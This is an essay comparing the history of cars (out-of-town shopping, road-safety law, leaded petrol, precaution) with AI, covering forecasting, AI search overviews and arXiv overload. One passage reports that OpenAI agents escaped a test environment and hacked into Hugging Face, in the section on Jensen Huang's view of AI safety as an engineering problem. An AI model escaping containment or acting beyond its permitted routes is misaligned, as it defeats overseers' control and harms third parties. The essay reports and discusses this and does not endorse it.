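Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The losses in the 1998 study of market towns were of a similar size, but large food stores caused them, not malls. On the other side, Estates Gazette's *Out of town shopping does not damage high streets claims BCSC report* describes a study of 12 English towns between 1980 and 1995, which the shopping-centre industry presented at its own conference. The study concluded that Sheffield and Dudley were declining before the Meadowhall and Merry Hill malls opened near them. However, a declining town can still lose trade to a mall.

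The Manchester researchers also thought that Britain was only a few years behind America in its demand for such malls, according to Building Design. Planners held the malls back for about twenty years. When planning control weakened in 1986, developers proposed more than 650,000 square metres of shops around Manchester within ten months, most of it outside existing centres. The researchers had judged the demand correctly, but they could not have known when a government would allow it to be met.

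Smaller out-of-town stores had spread before Margaret Thatcher's government relaxed the rules. Whysall, in *Revisiting the first wave of retail decentralisation*, identifies the first as the GEM store at West Bridgford, near Nottingham, which opened in 1964. Evers counts 32 superstores and hypermarkets in 1971 and 280 in 1980. So it was already clear, when the government relaxed the rules, that such shops might take trade from town centres. The government nevertheless dropped the Census of Distribution, a national survey of shops and their trade, ostensibly to save money. Councils then found it harder to prove that a new store would do harm.

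### Counting the misses

A bibliographer had told Wells of more than a hundred books and pamphlets of fiction about the future. Anyone who quotes Wells today is choosing a successful forecaster from among many, and usually leaves out his opinion that flying would never seriously change transport. A fairer test of foresight is to score every item on a list of forecasts made in advance.

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Richard Albright, 2002) checked 100 technical innovations that the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had considered very likely, in 1967, to arrive by the end of the century. Fewer than half arrived on time. If "very likely" means a chance of at least 80%, then 80 or more should have arrived, so Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. About 80% of their forecasts in computing and communications came true, which Albright attributed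 to steadily falling costs, but fewer than half did in other fields.

Even the 80% figure is weak evidence that people can foresee effects like Walmart, because the list was mostly inventions. Kahn and Wiener suggested in 1967 that people might carry two-way pocket phones, which was impressive for the time but comparable to predicting the car. The equivalent of predicting Walmart would have been predicting how pocket phones would change shops, newspapers or courtship.

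Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed the wider record of long-range forecasts in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and found it very hard to learn from. Most old forecasts are too vague to score, and the facts needed to score the rest may be missing. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so readers can't tell how confident they were. There is also usually no simple forecast to compare theirs with, so a high score might only mean that the questions were easy.

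Wells's forecast of London's population is hard to score because he never said exactly where London would end. He expected the city to grow to well over 20 million people. Greater London had only about 7 million in 2000, but he was imagining a city spread across much of southern England, and the whole area south of Nottingham and east of Exeter held more than 20 million. A claim like "Walmart was hard to predict" is even harder to test, because it contains no number and implies a failure rate that nobody has measured.

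### Asking which constraint has gone

Buchanan could visit a country that was a generation ahead in its use of cars, but no country is that far ahead with AI. Danco proposed a method that needs only the technology itself. The first step is to identify the constraint it removes. The next is to work out which businesses took their present form because of that constraint, and what a business could look like without it. Before the car, a grocer's customers had to live nearby, perhaps within a mile. After it, one store could serve everybody within 50 miles, and would probably look very different from a corner grocery.

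Danco worked this out knowing the outcome, but Wells had reasoned in much the same way 114 years earlier without knowing it. The reasoning worked well for housing, where the constraint was the length of the daily journey. It failed for shops because cheap transport removes two constraints at once. Customers can travel further to the goods, which leads to Walmart, and the goods can travel further to the customer, which leads to home delivery. Wells predicted home delivery. He could not have worked out from this method which would come first, or that Britain would eventually have plenty of both.

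Objections to building plans are a small test case for AI. Writing a good one used to take an evening and some knowledge of planning law, but a language model can now draft one in minutes. This removes the effort of writing as a constraint. Councils can invite comments from everyone partly because few people bother to write at length, and planning consultants charge people who want it done properly. Danco's questions therefore suggest that councils will get more objections, with longer and more legal-sounding arguments. Consultants will lose some of their simplest work, and planning officers will struggle to read everything.

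The method cannot be used to predict what happens after that. A council might use software to summarise the letters, give written comments less weight, or insist that objectors turn up in person. Summaries might leave the number of new houses much as it was, whereas compulsory attendance would favour people with free evenings. Developers can use the same software to write their replies. The outcome will depend largely on what ministers and courts allow, much as the location of the shops did.

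Danco's questions also concern constraints that a new technology removes, but it can create constraints too. Cars made distance matter less but made parking space scarce, which is a large part of why the shops moved. In the planning case, the officers' attention would be scarce, and a forecaster would need to ask who gets it.

### Whether forecasting has improved

AI systems now make forecasts themselves, and on short-range questions the best are about as good as professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

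In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a second benchmark, comparing AI with superforecasters, people who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. *The copier line*, a critique from August, notes that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Some of the parity may therefore come from people and AI models starting with the same good market price.

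Still, the improvement is real. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and now thinks they are close. (He works with an AI forecasting company.)

Matching the professionals makes good short-range forecasts cheaper, but it doesn't mean anyone can see further ahead than before. A typical question in these contests asks how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a given quarter. Forecasters can start from the previous quarter, everyone agrees how to settle the answer, and within months they learn how accurate they were. A forecast about where people will shop in thirty years has none of these advantages. Somebody also has to think of the question. Wells thought hard about cars and shops in the same book, but didn't ask how many of London's groceries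 would one day come from shops with car parks.

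## How road deaths and leaded petrol were brought under control

Because long-range forecasts are so unreliable, it matters a lot how well societies correct a technology's harms after they appear. Writers who find the car reassuring usually have road safety in mind, since a mile of driving is now far less likely to kill anyone than it was a century ago. Leaded petrol is less reassuring, because scientists warned about it before most drivers had bought any, and getting rid of it still took more than fifty years.

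### From the red flag to the seat belt

In 1861 Parliament limited self-propelled vehicles to 10 miles an hour on open roads and 5 in towns. The Locomotive Act of 1865, usually known as the Red Flag Act, cut the limits to 4 and 2, and required somebody to walk ahead carrying a red flag. Lexing Xie, a computer scientist who compared cars with AI in a 2019 blog post, calls the new limits draconian and blames lobbying by railway and horse-carriage interests. (She took her facts about cars from Wikipedia.)

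Parliament had in mind traction engines, heavy steam-powered machines that damaged roads and frightened horses. It dropped the flag requirement in 1878, seven years before Karl Benz built his petrol car, but somebody still had to walk in front. The Locomotives on Highways Act of 1896 ended that requirement for light vehicles and let them travel at 14 miles an hour. Earlier that year a car had killed a pedestrian in London while travelling, by Xie's account, at 4 miles an hour.

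The Motor Car Act of 1903 raised the speed limit to 20 miles an hour and created an offence of reckless driving. In 1930 Parliament abolished the limit, officially because the police couldn't enforce it. In 1934 a record 7,343 people died on the roads and 231,603 were injured. The Road Traffic Act of that year introduced a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas and a compulsory test for new drivers.

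The official casualty figures don't really support the idea that abolishing the speed limit caused the record number of deaths. In 1930, the last year of the old limit, 7,305 people died, and the number fell for two years before it rose again. The 1934 Act is more likely to have made a difference, because deaths fell by 11% the following year. But they later reached 9,169 in 1941, during the wartime blackout, and a peacetime peak of 7,985 in 1966.

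Seat belts arrived slowly too. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the Australian state of Victoria made people wear belts in 1970. Britain did so in January 1983, at first only for the front seats. Manufacturers had been fitting belts in new British cars since the 1960s, but only about 40% of drivers wore them. Several earlier bills had failed in Parliament, partly because opponents thought drivers should decide for themselves. Within months of the law, more than 90% were wearing them.

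### Who gets the blame for a crash

People in American cities argued fiercely about cars in the 1920s, as the historian Peter Norton describes in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). At first, newspapers and judges mostly blamed motorists for road deaths, since people on foot had always used the whole street. In 1923 more than 42,000 residents of Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car to have a device that limited it to 25 miles an hour. Local car dealers organised against the proposal, and voters rejected it.

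The alarmed car industry set out to change who was blamed for accidents, partly through a campaign against "jaywalking". A trade association also wrote free articles for newspapers, based on details of local accidents that reporters sent in, and these articles tended to blame the pedestrian. For the next few decades, safety work in America concentrated on better roads, driver education and policing, and largely neglected the design of the car.

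Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) that manufacturers knew how to protect people in a crash and had chosen not to. Whatever caused the crash, many injuries came from a "second collision" in which the occupant hit a rigid steering column or a hard dashboard. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in 1966. Later that year Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for new cars.

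This was more practical than trying to reform drivers. A regulator can deal with a handful of manufacturers, and a padded dashboard still protects people when the driver is drunk. Xie raises the same issue for AI when she asks whether liability for a mishap should fall on the person who built the system, that person's employer, or the producer of the original algorithm. She also wonders whether someone who uses a voice assistant is more like a driver or a passenger. If users are drivers, companies can tell them to be more careful, much as the car industry did.

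### Did the rules save lives?

According to official estimates, the road death rate in the United States fell from about 241 per billion vehicle miles in 1921 to about 55 in 1966 and 12 in 2024. In Great Britain it fell from about 165 in 1949 to about 5 in 2024.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to safety laws. The American rate fell by an average of about 3.3% a year between 1921 and 1966, before the federal government regulated car design, and by about 2.6% a year afterwards. Roads, hospitals and drivers were improving throughout. Early gains may also have been easier to make, so the slower fall after 1966 doesn't show that the law failed. Total deaths peaked at nearly 55,000 in 1972 and had fallen to 39,254 by 2024, even though Americans were driving more than twice as far.

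The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the new standards had saved no lives overall. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices. Peltzman instead used the pattern of deaths before regulation to estimate how many people would have died without it, and found that actual deaths were about the same. He argued that drivers take more risks when they feel safer. In his figures over time, fewer people died inside cars, but pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents increased.

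If Peltzman was right, safety rules shift some of the harm from drivers to people outside the car, which would make that harm an externality. Later studies have mostly found a much smaller effect than he did. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that introduced seat-belt laws at different times. They found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had assumed, and they found no significant evidence of more careless driving.

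Britain's 1983 seat-belt law gave a fairly clean test, because nearly everyone started wearing a belt at once. The statisticians Andrew Harvey and James Durbin (1986) estimated that deaths and serious injuries among car drivers fell by more than a fifth. They also found some increase in deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and rear-seat passengers, whom the law didn't cover. Peltzman would have predicted this pattern, although the gains to people in the front seats were much bigger than the losses. The police also got new breath-testing equipment in 1983, which may explain some of the improvement.

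### The red flag and the seat belt as arguments about AI

In debates about AI, opponents of regulation cite red flag laws to show that lawmakers can cripple a useful invention out of fear. Supporters cite seat belts, or traffic rules more generally. Bill Gates, for example, pointed out in *The risks of AI are real but manageable* (2023) that people responded to the first car crashes with speed limits, licences and safety standards instead of banning cars.

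The red flag Act is weaker evidence against caution than it looks. There were no petrol cars for it to hold back in its first twenty years. It probably did delay British motoring between 1885 and 1896, when French and German firms were getting started, but by the early 1930s Britain was making more cars than any other country in Europe. If Xie is right about the lobbying, the Act's supporters wanted to protect their businesses from competition, which also makes it poor evidence about excessive caution. The Act would more naturally support the narrower conclusion that a law written for one kind of machine can accidentally apply to a very different one, and needs prompt revision when it does.

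The seat belt is a better precedent, but it supports a less optimistic conclusion than "we adapted to cars, so we'll adapt to AI". Britain didn't require people to wear seat belts until 24 years after a good one existed. Officials could tell that belts worked because thousands of similar crashes happened every year, each too small to threaten the country. Some AI harms might not allow a second try. Seat belts also mostly protect the wearer, so they offer little guidance about harms to bystanders.

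Xie wanted AI researchers and society to act earlier than Parliament had in 1934, and do "better than merely reacting to a record number of accidents". She suggested that AI practitioners might need a licence and continuous monitoring, as doctors do. Her advice to act early is sensible, but the history contains few examples of how to follow it, because governments mostly wrote the successful rules after they had seen what went wrong.

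The legal scholar Guido Calabresi used to ask his first-year students whether they would have accepted the car in the first place. As Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, retells it, a malevolent god offers a gift that will make life more pleasant, in exchange for a thousand young lives a year, chosen at random. Nearly all the students refused. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the car. (Wittasek says cars were killing about 55,000 Americans a year when Calabresi published this in 1985, but the official count for that year was about 44,000.)

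The god demands a fixed number of deaths, whereas driving has become far less deadly. Nor was anybody ever offered the whole bargain, because people bought cars one at a time and each buyer added only a little to the total harm. Drivers also accept some of the risk in return for the benefit, but that doesn't apply to the 7,080 pedestrians killed on American roads in 2024. Wittasek notes that AI is unusual because the heads of three of the largest AI companies signed a public statement in 2023 that compared its risks to pandemics and nuclear war. Car manufacturers gave their first buyers no such warning.

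### Leaded petrol

Car engines in the early 1920s suffered from "knock", in which the fuel ignites too early and wastes power. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, knew of at least two remedies, alcohol and a compound called tetraethyl lead. In October 1921 he drove from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol mixed with 30% alcohol, and told other engineers that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". In 1924 General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to produce the lead compound, and kept the word "lead" out of the company's name and sales literature.

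Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. When the head of the service asked about this, Midgley replied that the company had collected no experimental data, but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. General Motors then paid a government agency, the Bureau of Mines, to test the exhaust on animals. The agency had to submit its draft reports to Ethyl for approval.

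In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within days of each other, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. New York State banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines reported that it had found no danger to the public in its animal studies. Several leading doctors objected that the Bureau had used too few animals for too short a time.

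The government called a conference on leaded petrol in Washington in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before anyone noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, said that conditions could be controlled in a factory but not across a whole country. Ethyl's president called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether industry should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. The organisers had meant to spend two or three days on alternatives, but the meeting lasted less than seven hours and hardly anyone mentioned them.

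Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers, and found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might still cause disease, and urged the government to pay for further research. The government did not, and for the next forty years Ethyl and General Motors funded all the studies.

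One of the industry's supporters had argued that 27 months of public sales without any known poisonings showed that the product was safe. This was weak evidence, because Henderson expected the harm to appear slowly and so would also have predicted no known poisonings in the first two years.

Robert Kehoe, the industry's chief scientist on leaded petrol, made a similar mistake. He compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead in the body was normal. After critics objected, he went to a remote Mexican village and found lead in people's food and utensils there too. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists, including the geochemist Clair Patterson, showed that human activity had raised the lead in people's bodies to hundreds of times its level before the industrial revolution.

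By the mid-1970s, cars were releasing roughly 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in the United States and about as much in Europe. Lead impairs children's attention and learning, and there seems to be no safe level. The United States began removing it from petrol partly for health reasons and partly to protect catalytic converters. The Oxford Lead Symposium explains that car makers were adopting converters to reduce other pollution, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. The Environmental Protection Agency also ordered a reduction on health grounds, in case somebody invented a converter that could tolerate lead. The industry fought the order in court and lost.

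Leaded petrol was off the American market by 1986 and banned in Europe by 2000, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*. Algeria, the last country to sell it for ordinary cars, stopped in July 2021. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, noted that it took two years to put lead into American petrol and sixty to remove it. Children's blood lead levels fell quickly after leaded petrol was withdrawn, but lead remains in the soil.

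Some writers use this history as a model for AI. Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) compares deliberately destructive AI with mustard gas, and AI that can be used for good or ill with dynamite. It compares leaded petrol with useful AI that does harm because its makers took too little care, such as Amazon's software for screening job applications, which learned to mark down women. It also says that General Motors suppressed alcohol as an alternative to lead because nobody could patent it. That is broadly fair, but it leaves out cost. Midgley had estimated that making enough alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. But by 1925 he was publicly denying that any alternative existed, which he knew to be false.

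Lead poisoning from petrol was unintended, but it had been anticipated. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary on AI from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, distinguishes between governments that fail to detect a danger and those that detect it but fail to act. Lead was mostly a case of the second failure, so an independent laboratory with a budget would have helped more than better forecasts.

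### Easy to change, or easy to understand

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, but has become hard to change by the time they are known. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma, and lead in petrol was one of his examples.

Banning leaded petrol in 1925 would have cost little, because few cars depended on it and petrol companies in other countries were already using alcohol blends. But nobody could yet measure the damage lead was doing to the public. By the time scientists could, leaded petrol was locked in. Car makers had designed engines around it and refineries had invested in making it, so switching would have meant changing engines and refineries together.

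Ethyl also worked to strengthen the lock-in. By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained its product, and the company refused to supply wholesalers who cut prices or sold alcohol blends. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, on the grounds that it was entirely safe. Even the knowledge of how to do without lead disappeared, and a researcher who began studying alcohol fuel in 1974 did not know that anyone had done so before him.

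The catalytic converter gave car makers a reason to want unleaded petrol. It also let governments change the fuel gradually, since new cars could use unleaded while old cars that needed leaded petrol kept using it until they wore out. A town built around driving is harder to change than petrol, partly because streets and shops last much longer than cars.

Collingridge's dilemma, in which people know too little at the start to act, fits this history imperfectly, because Henderson and Hamilton knew enough in 1925 to justify a delay. The conference in effect required them to prove that the public would come to harm, and they couldn't. If Ethyl had instead had to prove that its product was safe, the same evidence would have kept leaded petrol off the market. The outcome for AI may also depend a good deal on which side has to provide the proof while the evidence is still thin.

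### Late lessons and false alarms

Leaded petrol is one of many cases in two collections by the EU's European Environment Agency. The first appeared in 2001, and the second, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added cases such as mercury poisoning and tobacco smoke. Both examine whether governments could have acted sooner, and they are the main source for anyone who wants to generalise about such delays.

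| Harm | Early warning | Action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898, factory inspector's report | 1999, general ban | 101 years |
| Lead paint inside American homes | 1914, first reported death of a child | 1971, ban | 57 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1925, Washington conference | Phase-outs in the US and Europe | 50 to 70 years |
| Mercury at Minamata, Japan | 1956, disease officially identified | 1968, factory stopped the process | 12 years |

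The delays were long even where the cause was fairly clear. The 2013 report gives several reasons, including obstruction by companies, poorly evaluated information and governments that preferred to leave things as they were. It recommends independent research, long-term monitoring and serious study of alternatives, all of which were missing in 1925. It also defends the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should sometimes act against a plausible danger before they have proof.

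However, these cases are a biased sample. The editors chose topics with help from advisers, including an academy of occupational and environmental health, and invited authors who had been substantially involved in their subjects. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that in most of its cases warnings existed and nobody acted, and that the 2001 volume should have included false alarms but did not. The Cambridge Network, announcing the second report, said the first had covered concerns that later evidence showed to justify action.

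Suppose that scientists issued 200 warnings, of which 20 were right, and governments ignored them all. A book about those 20 could be accurate and still leave its readers unaware that only 10% of the warnings were right.

In the 2013 report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that people had called false alarms. They judged that in only four of them had regulators mistakenly acted on a risk that wasn't real: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and southern leaf corn blight, a maize disease. The rest were real risks, unsettled questions, alarms that never led to regulation, or cases where reducing one risk increased another. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

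This is a useful answer to people who cite long lists of silly scares, since most of the cases didn't hold up as examples when checked. But it doesn't show that only 4 warnings in 88 are wrong, because the list contains only cases that somebody had complained about. The four also exclude mistaken alarms that regulators ignored. The response to one of the four, the swine flu alarm, caused some deaths as well as costing money.

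A better test would use warnings that the editors picked before anyone knew how they would turn out, and the 2013 report has a few. It warned that certain insecticides could harm honeybees, and in 2018 the EU banned outdoor use of three of them because of the risk to bees. It also warned that mobile phones might cause brain tumours, but a 2024 systematic review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that the record is more mixed when the editors choose warnings without hindsight.

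The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames much of the opposition to precaution on vested interests and on scientists who demand too much proof. That was true of the opposition to precaution over lead, but it doesn't adequately answer people who worry about the downsides of caution, of which nuclear power is a serious example.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear plants and burned more fossil fuel, which raised the price of electricity. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that people used less heating in very cold weather, and estimated that this caused more deaths than the accident. Germany also closed nuclear plants and replaced much of their output with coal. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2019) estimated that the extra air pollution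 killed about 1,100 people a year.

Both figures come from statistical models and depend on what would otherwise have supplied the electricity. A country that replaced nuclear power with wind or solar would have had fewer deaths. Still, nobody could reasonably call the closures harmless. They would probably count as cases where reducing one risk increased another, so they wouldn't appear among Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms however many people they killed.

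### Is AI safety an engineering problem?

In September 2026 there was a dispute over how much of this history applies to AI. *Don't ship the product* (Dina, 2026) reports an interview that Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, gave to the journalist Ezra Klein. AI agents from OpenAI had recently escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Huang said this revealed two engineering problems. He said the testers needed to isolate the agents properly and tell them which ways of reaching their goal were off limits.

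Huang thought that the companies building AI should solve these problems, and that a company with an unready product shouldn't release it. He said that Nvidia spends about 80% of its effort on checking its designs, whereas most AI labs spend 80% on making their systems more capable. He expected the labs' balance to reverse. He said that if they really couldn't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

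Huang had much less patience with predictions of disaster. He called the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton irresponsible for estimating a 10% chance of societal destruction, and pointed out that Hinton had once wrongly advised people to stop training radiologists. He told CBS News (2026) much the same about predictions of extinction. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that Huang put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero a few weeks after saying labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Hinton's wrong forecast about radiologists is a fair reason to trust his other forecasts less, but it doesn't justify putting the risk at zero.

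Klein cited a letter from more than 1,300 lab employees, who said competition made it hard for any one company to slow down. Huang rejected this and said nobody was forcing the labs to ship untested products. Nobody forced Uber's engineers to switch off their test car's emergency brake either, but they were worried about how the car would look compared with its competitors.

In *Late Lessons, Jensen Huang and AI*, a large online collection, the risk scientist Andrew Maynard (2026) compares Huang's position with the two European reports. He examines where the reports support Huang, where they challenge him and where they don't transfer to AI. Maynard prepared the collection with extensive help from Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, and reviewed the results. One piece is an essay by Claude. Anthropic has an interest in how AI is regulated, and Maynard co-wrote a chapter of the 2013 report,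 so the reports themselves are a better source for their findings.

The reports give Huang some support. Hansen and Tickner accept that false alarms can be costly, and their swine flu case shows that an alarmed government can do harm. Huang also favours outside auditors, and he said that companies which ship unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability, though Ethyl faced little of either in 1925.

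The leaded petrol case, however, counts against expecting a product's builders to keep it safe. Midgley understood the engineering as well as anyone and had a workable alternative, but his employer still chose lead. The Bureau of Mines was a kind of outside auditor, but General Motors paid for its study and Ethyl could edit the report. Huang's auditors would therefore need funding and publication rights that the AI companies didn't control.

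Maynard objects that an engineering approach overlooks risks that come from people and politics. *Jensen Huang's resignation as NVIDIA's CEO reveals a very human vulnerability* (Maynard, 2026) presents Huang's resignation in November 2026 as an example of a risk that Nvidia's engineers probably hadn't planned for. That may be so, but one executive's departure is very weak evidence about whether engineers can make AI safe.

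Austin Long, a doctoral student who works with safety engineers, explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026) that in safety engineering, designers first draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for, then argue that it is safe under stated conditions. Long doubts that anyone yet knows how to do this for very capable AI. The choice of boundary mattered a great deal even for something as simple as a fuel additive, because tetraethyl lead worked very well inside the engine but the people it poisoned were mostly out on the street.

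## How AI changes life for people who do not use it

Pedestrians breathed lead from other people's petrol. AI also affects people who choose not to use it, according to Dix, but he didn't say how. Cars affected people who didn't drive in several ways: drivers took their custom elsewhere, traffic filled roads that buses also used, shops within walking distance closed, wider roads attracted more driving, and governments paid more attention to motorists. Each of these may have a counterpart in AI. All are structural risks, and the evidence for them ranges from a randomised experiment to argument alone.

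### Websites that lose their visitors

For many searches, Google now has AI write a short answer, called an AI Overview, and puts it above the ordinary results with links to its sources. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites an estimate that 43% of American searches produced an AI Overview by July 2026, up from 15% a year earlier. The websites that used to get the clicks are roughly in the position of a high-street grocer after a retail park opened. Unlike the retail park, which sold its own stock, Google assembles its answers from the websites that lose the visits.

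The best measurement of how Google's AI overviews affect clicks on ordinary results comes from an experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one group the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap, while a control group saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked on 38% fewer ordinary results than people for whom it was hidden (0.38 per search compared with 0.61). On other searches the two groups clicked about equally often, so the overviews very probably caused the difference.

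The people who saw overviews were no happier with their searches than the people who didn't. They also clicked on just as many adverts, so the websites lost visits and Google apparently lost nothing. Google has said that the visits it still sends are of higher quality, but in a later summary with slightly revised figures Agarwal and Sen found that visitors stayed no longer on the sites they reached. (All the participants used Chrome on a desktop computer, and people on phones may behave differently.)

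The 38% loss in clicks applies only to searches with an overview, which made up 42% of searches in the experiment. If the other searches lead to about as many clicks per search as these would have without overviews, the loss across all searches is 0.42 × 38%, or about 16%.

Publishers report larger losses than that. Google sent them a third less search traffic worldwide in the year to November 2025, and 38% less in the United States, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat reported in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026). But the same data show a fall of only 21% worldwide, and 22% in the United States, since May 2023. If both sets of figures are right, traffic rose by about 18% worldwide and 26% in the United States between May 2023 and November 2024, before it fell. The American presidential election in November 2024 probably accounts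 for part of that peak. *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge* quotes Nic Newman, who wrote the report that published the data, as saying it was "not clear how much of this is down to AI overviews".

DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That was DMG's worst case, and the company wanted the regulator to act. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a trade body's survey of premium publishers that found a median fall of 10% in visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025.

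As with the superstores, small businesses seem to have suffered most. Over two years, visits from search engines fell by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Total page views across all the publishers fell by only 6%, because readers also arrived directly or through emails and apps. Axios considered that fall normal for a year without big elections. The magazine company Condé Nast now gets only a quarter of its visits from search, but PPC Land reports that its revenue rose in 2025 through subscriptions, events and licensing.

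The effect also depends on what a website offers. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French, because Google introduced AI overviews in the United States in 2024 but not yet in Germany or France. English articles lost about 5% of their search visits relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. An earlier version of the study put the loss at 15%, and other papers still cite that figure. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so search visits from American readers could have fallen by as much as 14%.

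*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compares adult communities on Reddit, a large discussion site, with the site's other communities. Google doesn't use the adult communities in its AI overviews. Daily comments in the other communities rose by 12% relative to the adult ones, and the gain was more than twice as large in communities based on advice and personal experience as in those based on facts. An AI summary can replace a factual answer more easily than a discussion of what living in Paris is like. The extra gain for experience-based communities mostly disappeared after Google launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions.

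Regulators have tried to let websites opt out of Google's AI overviews. Until 2026 a site could keep its content out of overviews only by giving up ordinary search traffic. In June the British regulator ordered Google to change this, and on 31 August Google offered every website in the world a setting that removes it from overviews without affecting its search ranking. Liu tracked about 22,000 sites that had already blocked AI companies from collecting their text, and so seemed most likely to opt out. A week after Google introduced the setting, more than 99.5% of those with full records were still appearing in overviews, and there was no sign of sites opting out by mid-November.

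Liu suggests that a site which leaves gives up its place to a competitor. Agarwal and Sen add that the overview will still appear, made from other people's pages, so the site that left doesn't get its visitors back. One website that withdraws is therefore much like one shopper who keeps walking to the high street. Paying sites for their content, or making links more prominent on the page, would do more than a right to leave.

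So far the losers are publishers. A reader who ignores the overview and scrolls down to the links is no worse off until websites shrink, close or start charging, and there are some signs of this. Business Insider is cutting about a quarter of its staff as AI answers reduce its traffic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff*). The magazine publisher Future is also making redundancies, and the British audience of its technology site Tom's Guide is 55% smaller than before overviews began (Tobitt, 2026, *Fresh redundancies at Future as tech brands hurt by AI Overviews*). *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers* (McPhee, 2026) describes charities losing visitors who search for health information. But companies cut staff for many reasons, and nobody seems to have measured how much less there is to read as a result.

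### A longer queue for everyone

When a road fills with cars, the bus gets stuck too. Something similar has happened to arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before a journal publishes them. Volunteer moderators check the submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024, and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10% a year for the first eight years and 40% a year for the next two. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators.

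On 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators had to restrain only the few people who greatly exceeded it. AI has made that limit much less certain. Papers now take little effort to write, and moderators can't give them all enough attention, just as planning officers can't when they receive too many well-written objections.

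A small share of authors cause much of the extra work. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that these authors submit many low-quality papers, and that other people's good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. A researcher who wrote a paper without AI may face the same wait. This delay is an externality, like traffic congestion, and is probably the clearest case so far of AI making things worse for people who don't use it.

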